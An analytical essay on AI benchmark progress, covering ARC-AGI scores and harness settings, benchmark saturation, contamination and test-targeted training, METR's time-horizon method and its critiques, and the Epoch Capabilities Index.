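Language models did badly on the test for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Programs that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations did better, scoring about 20% in the first contest. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more computing. Those runs cost about $200 and more than $1,000 per task, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Within a year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents per task.

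ARC Prize released a successor, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but combines several rules in one task. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it, so people as a group "solve 100%" of the tasks. The average participant scored about 60%. The best AI systems scored under 5% at launch. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85% in February 2026.

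ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on 25 March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning (Chollet, 2026). ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people completed every game.

ARC Prize scores efficiency rather than the share of games won. On each level, it compares the number of actions a system took with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as people earns 1% for that level. This makes low scores look lower and means that a typical person scores below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

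When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. ARC Prize revised its paper in April, and it now ranks Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. Newer models did no better that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and, on the same day, also 99.9%.

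### Two scores for one model

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the cause of this difference. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

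OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output text. Chollet accepted the point, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but found that acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

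ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra are the two settings above. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before acting.

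| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra nearly completed the test with its memory intact, even at the lowest setting. Extra thinking helped a good deal in the runs without memory, but the results never matched those with it. Astra could therefore clearly learn the rules of the games, and in the Standard harness it mostly lacked a record of what it had already worked out. The runs with memory also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

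Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's 99.9% score depends on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That is a good reason not to rank it against another company's Standard score. The objection is weaker when comparing Astra with people, who remember their own reasoning while they play. For that comparison, the Provider Adapter score is arguably fairer than the Standard score.

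The most comparable scores for a chart over time are 0.5% in March and 62.7% in September, but even these may not have been measured under identical conditions. ARC Prize calls the Standard harness an "apples-to-apples" comparison across providers, but that doesn't mean the harness stayed the same for six months. The March models would probably have scored higher with better memory, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But even a tenfold gain would have left them at 5%, so the harness can't explain most of the rise.

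ARC Prize had also predicted that AI systems would go on needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. This prediction failed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. These people had not been selected for skill at puzzles, and they tried about nine games in a 90-minute session. Expert players with more time would have been harder to beat, but the prediction was about ordinary people.

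### How long each test lasted

| Test and release date | People | Best model at launch | Later scores (months after release) | Changes in the task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Nov 2023 | 70% (specialists) | 39% | 77% (10), 92% (24), 94% (27) | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Jan 2025, no tools | Not measured | 9% | 38% (10), 57% (15) | Cut from 3,000 questions to 2,500 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Jul 2025 | Not measured | About 5% | 31% (6), 98% (14) | 50 problems at launch, 43 corrected ones for the last score |
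| ARC-AGI-1, Nov 2019 | 97% and 98% (two people) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 5% (54), 88% (61), 98% (75) | People took the private tasks, recent models a separate "semi-private" set |
| ARC-AGI-2, Mar 2025 | About 60% on average | Under 5% | 38% (8), 85% (11) | Semi-private set for the later scores |
| ARC-AGI-3, Mar 2026 | About 48% on average (estimate) | 0.5% | 30% (4), 63% (6), 99.9% with Provider Adapter (6) | Human average is from the public games, model scores from the semi-private ones |

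The later scores were the highest as of their dates and may since have been beaten. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, is newer than every model in the table. Google released it on 28 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

ARC-AGI-1 lasted far longer than the rest, and for most of that time it seemed to support the claim that such puzzles resist scaling. There is good evidence for the narrower of the claim's two meanings, which is that making a language model larger and training it on more text does not help much. Models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but their scores rose by only five points. In 2025, ARC Prize gave its top paper award to a paper on a network with about 7 million parameters that scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many parameters and scored 0%, although the small network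 was built for this kind of puzzle and can't do anything else.

The broad version of the claim, that systems built on language models would stay stuck however much computing their developers used, was wrong. o3 broke through after a new kind of training taught it to reason step by step, and it scored higher still with more computing per task. Astra's Standard score also rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. These are also forms of scaling, though they differ from enlarging the model. OpenAI does not publish how large its models are or how it trains them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from size, training or new methods.

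The table also gives no evidence that tasks easy for people now last longer than tasks hard for them. Models took eleven months to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are easy for people, and fourteen months to solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems.

### What 60 benchmarks have in common

These six tests are famous, and a wider sample is needed to see which kinds of test last. The most systematic attempt so far is a study of 60 text benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, including their age, size, language, answer format, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public.

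Akhtar and colleagues speak of five hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate quickly, though the full paper lists six.

| Expected to saturate faster | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tests, compared with private ones | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests, compared with multilingual ones | Higher raw rate, but those tests were 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or partly synthetic tests, compared with human-written ones | Unclear, since the synthetic tests were new; expert-curated tests did better than crowdsourced ones |
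| Tests with a fixed choice of answers, compared with open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | Some support for age, none for popularity once age was taken into account |
| Tests that generate questions from templates | No significant difference |

Only the hypotheses about age and expert curation had any support. In a statistical model that included the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller tests more saturated.

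Test size affects the index partly because of how the index works. A larger test has a smaller expected error, so the same five scores give a lower index on a test with more questions. The smaller error helps to rank models, but it doesn't mean that the tasks stay difficult for longer. The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on a judgment call. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band (of five, from "very low" to "very high"), though their ranking hardly changed.

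There is only weak evidence that keeping a benchmark private doesn't slow its saturation. Akhtar and colleagues present the benefit of privacy as a myth disproved, and their finding has received a lot of attention. But they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 others, so privacy could still slow saturation considerably.

The index also measures only the first of the two conditions, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. They cite ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended when developers found a better method. They also list ARC-AGI among the expert-made tests that stayed unsaturated for a long time. That example no longer holds for ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, on which several models now score above 97%.

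### Why the scores rose so fast

Scores on a test can rise from near zero to near the ceiling because models have become more capable, because developers trained for the test, because the answers leaked into the training data, or because the test's designers picked tasks that were only just out of reach. All of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

Designers pick tasks just beyond current models, so the curves start low and begin to rise soon afterwards. On the logistic curve in the earlier example, a test that starts at 4.7% reaches 50% in half the time that a test starting at 0.2% needs. Designers have little reason to prefer the harder test, because a test that every model fails can't rank the models. The rules of Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models could already answer. Such a filter also keeps some questions that the models missed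 by bad luck, so scores can rise a little on a second attempt even if the models haven't improved.

Chollet wrote ARC-AGI-1 before language models could attempt it, so he could not have adjusted it to their abilities, and models took five years to solve it. ARC Prize designed each of the next two tests while models were catching up with the previous one, and says that its benchmarks must advance along with AI. Models solved both much faster, but they were also improving faster by then, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection. Selection explains only the low initial scores and the early rise, not a score of 98%, which a model can reach only if it is able to solve the tasks.

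Leaked answers are easier to test for, because a model that has memorised answers should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, and those that could more readily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The leading models lost very little. Leaks therefore inflated some scores but explain little of the leading models' progress on that test.

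OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. This arrangement worried many people, but it also allows a more direct comparison. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, it solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 OpenAI had never seen (50%). This is the opposite of what a leak would produce, although it doesn't show that access made no difference, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. A leak is an even less likely explanation for Astra's 97.6%, since it missed only about one problem in the entire set.

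There is less evidence for ARC-AGI-3. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, from Agno, a company that sells software for AI agents, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37% on the public games unaided and 96% when given notes from a stronger model. The games are evidently much easier for a player who knows the rules, so even a brief description in the training data could raise a score a great deal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system with a self-reported 100% on the public games in July. Because anyone can study those games, ARC Prize bases its main results on games it hasn't published.

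Training aimed at the test is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a developer can do it without a leak, by writing thousands of similar puzzles and training on those. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, which the rules allow. In late 2025 ARC Prize found another sign of such training in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, but the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them, so it must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

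If such training taught only the format, scores should collapse when the format or the rules change. They largely did in early 2025, when versions of o3 scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. The small network that won the paper award also fell, from 45% to 8%. But later frontier models did well on ARC-AGI-2, and some then did well on games that look nothing like the original grids. Models also now solve open mathematical problems, which had no answers to leak.

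Most of the rise on these tests therefore probably reflects real gains. Leaks contributed a little to frontier models' scores, and training for the format contributed more on ARC-AGI, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. Between March and September 2026, developers knew what an ARC-AGI-3 game looked like and had 25 public examples to imitate. To find out how much that helped, someone would have to test Astra on games of an unfamiliar kind and compare it with people who are also new to them. ARC Prize has a fully private set of games, but it can't test commercial models on them without sending the games to the developers' computers.

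## March 2025: task difficulty measured in human working time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale that would cover both GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, and the models of 2025. GPT-2 would fail almost every task on the tests of 2025, while the 2025 models would get nearly full marks on any test easy enough for GPT-2. The researchers also objected that many existing tasks are artificial, and that choosing tasks because current models fail at them biases any comparison with people. They proposed the time horizon, which uses human working time as the common unit.

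METR began with nine models from 2023 and 2024 and tasks that take people a minute or more. On those tasks, the time horizon seemed to be doubling about every six months, but about every three months when only the 2024 models were counted, so any forecast would have depended on the choice of models. METR could not resolve this with older models because GPT-3 failed every task, so the team wrote a set of much shorter tasks that let them extend the chart back to GPT-2.

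### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite has 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model that someone has deliberately damaged |

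A program scores every result. The people who wrote the SWAA tasks had not seen how any model performed on them, so they could not pick tasks that models happened to do well or badly on.

For the longer tasks, METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and averaged about five years of experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks on a special web page, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each timing, too large an error for a task that takes two seconds. Altogether, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

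A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average, because a few very slow attempts affect it less. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR had to estimate the times for 21 HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench everyone had eight hours, so all seven tasks count as eight hours long. A model passes a RE-Bench task if it matches the average score of the people who worked for about eight hours.

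### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Each model attempts each task about eight times, in a simple harness that lets it run commands and Python code. Every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that a large group does not dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve for each model:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve from the two-benchmark example, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. Because the difficulty comes from human times and not from AI scores, one model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR has tested.

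Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At 80% success, the ratio of failures to successes is 1/4, so (27/289)^β = 1/4 and β is about 0.585. For a 40-hour task, or 2,400 minutes, the ratio is (2,400/289)^0.585, or about 3.45, which gives a predicted success rate of 1/4.45, or about 22%.

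According to the curve, Opus 4.5 would complete more than a fifth of tasks that take a person a full working week. This is an extrapolation, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The horizon itself is also uncertain. In a post on the method's limits from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes and says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. With the same β, the ends of that interval would give success rates of 14% and 40% on a 40-hour task.

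In practice, a 50% success rate reflects a mixture of tasks that a model always passes or always fails and tasks that it passes only some of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

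A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so repetition doesn't make a task longer.

### The original trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 frontier models on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes and gave a doubling time of 212 days.

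To calculate the interval, they randomly resampled the tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long differ widely in how hard they are for models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon without changing the slope. If all the human times were ten times too long, the slope would again stay the same, but models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the chart shows, a little under two years.

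An error in the trend's slope changes the forecast more than an error in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculate this from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, which is about eight doublings short of a month of human work (167 hours). If o1's true horizon were half as long, models would reach one month 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

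An exponential curve fits the original data far better than linear growth does, but the data don't rule out a curve that eventually levels off, since its early part looks exponential too. There were early signs of faster growth. o3 was well above the long-run line, and the doubling time seemed shorter for models from 2024 and 2025, though there were only seven of them. METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

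### Messier tasks, SWE-bench and other domains

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Programs can score the results, nobody has to cooperate or compete with anyone, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment changes little unless the model acts on it. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the model lacks an easy way to check its answer. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

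Each extra point of messiness lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. However, models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the less messy half. On tasks under an hour long, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the messier half of the tasks should have been the headline result, because no model passed more than 30% of it. This is a fair warning about how well models perform, though the scores are low partly because messier tasks tend to be longer. None of the tasks is very messy, so we can infer little from the equal growth rates about jobs like writing a research paper.

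Making a task messier for people may not make it harder for a model. METR took a task of finding a fact in a folder of papers, gave the files meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant document from the instructions. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the name in the instructions, found nothing because the file's name was slightly different, and guessed.

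Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source software projects. Horizons again grew exponentially but faster, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

The human times probably explain at least part of the difference. For SWE-bench, annotators estimated how long a task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks estimated at less than 15 minutes. If the estimates for easy tasks are too short, the horizons of weak models come out too low, and later progress looks faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly longer on SWE-bench.

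In July 2025, METR extended the comparison to other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Kwa says that horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If horizons for computer use also double every seven months, they are three to four years behind those for software. Kwa also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

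In a comment on Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Witkin replied that the other domains add little independent evidence. Annotators guessed many of the human times, and the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways. The SWE-bench result shows that guessed times can distort a growth rate considerably, so the similar trends are weaker evidence than they seem. The gap for computer use is better supported. Annotators' figures for the easiest SWE-bench tasks were too low by a factor of about eight, and only a much larger error would produce a gap of 40 to 100 times.

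Second Thoughts gives a reason to expect growth rates to differ as well. Solar panels and wind turbines both get cheaper as factories make more of them, but solar prices fall faster. AI may likewise improve faster at some kinds of work than at others.

Even within software, longer tasks aren't always harder for models. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with real payments, and a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

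### Disputed human times

Witkin mainly criticizes how METR measured human working time. He estimates that about three people did each HCAST task, and METR found most of them through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed. The speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin argues that most people earned more by working slowly.

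Kwa and colleagues instead say the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Both effects are possible, since someone might abandon a hopeless task early and take their time over a promising one.

Other choices make the tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that most people had to stop after eight hours and that METR averaged only the successful attempts. On a task that takes most people ten hours, only the faster people would finish in time to be counted. Kwa agrees that treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer would raise the measured lengths. Some of the errors therefore cancel, but nobody has measured whether the lengths are too long or too short overall.

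The clearest evidence that the times are too long for experienced employees comes from METR itself. It gave a few real problems from its own software to both the staff who maintained that software and outside contractors. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. On the four problems with times for both groups, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin concludes that if an engineer with the right background needs only one hour for a "five-hour" task, the five-hour figure exaggerates how much of that engineer's work a model can replace.

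METR doesn't dispute this. It says its times describe someone with little or no context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The three models that tried the same problems did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Four problems are too few to establish a conversion rate, but they show that anyone who uses a horizon to estimate how much of an experienced engineer's work a model could do will probably overestimate it by a large factor.

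Witkin argues that errors in the human times change the chart's slope unless they are the same at every task length. The usual defence of the chart is that such errors change only its level. Experts may have little advantage on a task that takes seconds and a large one on a task that takes hours. If so, METR has exaggerated the range of task lengths, and the true doubling time is longer. The SWE-bench comparison supports his reasoning, although the error there was in the other direction.

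There are 11.7 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes. If the two seconds are right but the 110 minutes should be 22, there are only 9.4 doublings, and by a rough calculation the doubling time rises from 207 days to about 260. If the 110 minutes are too high by a factor of 18, it rises to about 320 days. Growth would still be exponential and remarkably fast in either case.

Kwa similarly argues that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would not change the long-run doubling time much. A recent change in the rate of progress is harder to establish because it depends on a narrow range of long tasks. Kwa cites his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR has no measured human times for most of the longer tasks, and that errors in the estimated lengths of those tasks could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller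 than it was.

Witkin also points out that METR's intervals treat the human times as exact. This is true of the intervals on the chart, but in a separate check, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random error and found that the trend changed little. Random errors tend to cancel over so many tasks, but the check can't detect an error that all the testers shared.

Models may also have seen some of the tasks before. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of these, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without solutions. Memorised answers would raise the horizons, and would steepen the trend if newer models had memorised more. Neither side has measured how much memorisation occurred on METR's suite. The problems from METR's own software had never been public, and models did roughly as well on them as the contractors' times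 predicted. This is mild evidence that leaks explain only a small part of the results.

### The 50% bar and higher reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the 50% success threshold. Many readers share his concern, since few people would give work to a system that fails half the time. Kwa agrees that some tasks need success rates above 98% before automating them is worthwhile. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to measure. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability.

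Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of which could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

The agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is weaker evidence than it looks. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and Kwa says the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the whole curve.

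The 50% and 80% horizons have also diverged. In the nine months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, from 59 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon less than doubled, from 15 to 27 minutes. METR's confidence intervals are too wide for two models to establish a trend, but someone who wanted dependable work from these models would have seen much less progress than the usual chart of 50% horizons shows.

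The suite also had few tasks at the lengths that mattered most in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, but *How to game the METR plot* notes that there were only six, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that a developer could raise its model's horizon just by training on such contests. It also questions whether the logistic curve suits the data. A METR employee replied in the comments that many other curves fit about as well and give the same exponential trend. That supports the doubling time, but the 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve.

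The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate high-reliability horizons from an explanation of why models fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and a failure at any step ruined the whole. A model that completes half of all one-day tasks would then complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it would have to survive both days:

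success = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, so the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

Under the formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about one year after reaching 50%. They would reach 90% after about two years, 99% after four and 99.9% after six.

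Ord's formula fits the results for Opus 4.5 badly. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The table compares the two curves when both have the same 50% horizon.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
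| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The two curves' predicted success rates on the 40-hour task differ by a factor of about 70. Opus 4.5 can do tasks of about four minutes with 99% reliability if the failure rate is constant, but tasks of only about seven seconds according to METR's curve.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that models become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. He also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, although the Weibull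 curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Nobody therefore knows how long a task these models can do with 99% reliability.

Ord had mentioned another explanation for the falling rate in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half the tasks are hard for a model, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task. On one-hour tasks, the model passes 6% of the hard ones and 96% of the easy ones, or 51% overall. On two-hour tasks, it passes almost none of the hard ones and 92% of the easy ones, or 46% overall. Doubling the length hardly reduces success, so the model appears to become much more reliable in the second hour, but only because it has already failed most of the hard tasks in the first.

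Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these explanations can't be distinguished using a curve of success against task length if the curve has the shape that METR or Hamilton fitted and a β or k of at most 1. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish them, and METR ran each task several times. If the failure rate is constant within each task, passing the same one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, because both require two hours without failure at the same failure rate. If the rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour of the two-hour task than in a repeat of the one-hour task, so passing the one-hour task twice should be less likely than passing the two-hour task once.

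In the original data for five frontier models, Zhao found that passing two tasks of a given length was more likely than passing one task twice as long. This is evidence against a failure rate that falls or stays constant as a task goes on. On the enlarged suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data can't confirm the second assumption.

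If Zhao is right, either models become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model. The second explanation fits the GPT-5 results. Among tasks of similar length, the model always passed a third and always failed another third. Zhao says that separating the two explanations would require testing models on the same task at several lengths.

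## Since October 2025: one capability scale from many benchmarks

A time horizon depends on how long people took to do each task, and METR's critics dispute many of those times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times, because Epoch AI infers each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the scores of AI models alone. Estimating all of these together is hard because most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks.

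### Comparing models that never took the same test

Ho and colleagues, whose method the ECI uses, had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, an average of about seven benchmarks per model. Comparisons between old and new models therefore often depend on models that came in between.

For example, if every benchmark has a slope of 1, the natural logarithm of a model's odds of success equals its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. An old model, A, scores 50% on test X, so its ability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on X. The logarithm of its odds, 88 to 12, is about 2, so B is about two units above A. B scores only 12% on a harder test, Y, which puts Y about two units above B. A new model, C, scores 50% on Y, so it is about four units above A.

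The result depends heavily on B. If B had scored 95% on X, C would be 4.9 units above A, so a change of seven percentage points near the top of one test would move C by almost a whole unit. A single odd score matters less when there are many linking models. Ho and colleagues left out every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, partly for this reason.

In the real calculation, the slopes are unknown too. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimise the squared errors in the predicted scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so if the abilities rise over time, it is because newer models got better scores.

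On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the fitted numbers account for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A single ability score averages over such differences, so the choice of benchmarks can determine which company appears to be ahead.

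The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make it count twice without adding new information about the models.

### What a point is worth

The unit of ability is as arbitrary as the zero point, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch AI fixes both for the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the difference in ability between them. These two models have no error bars on Epoch AI's chart because their scores are fixed by definition.

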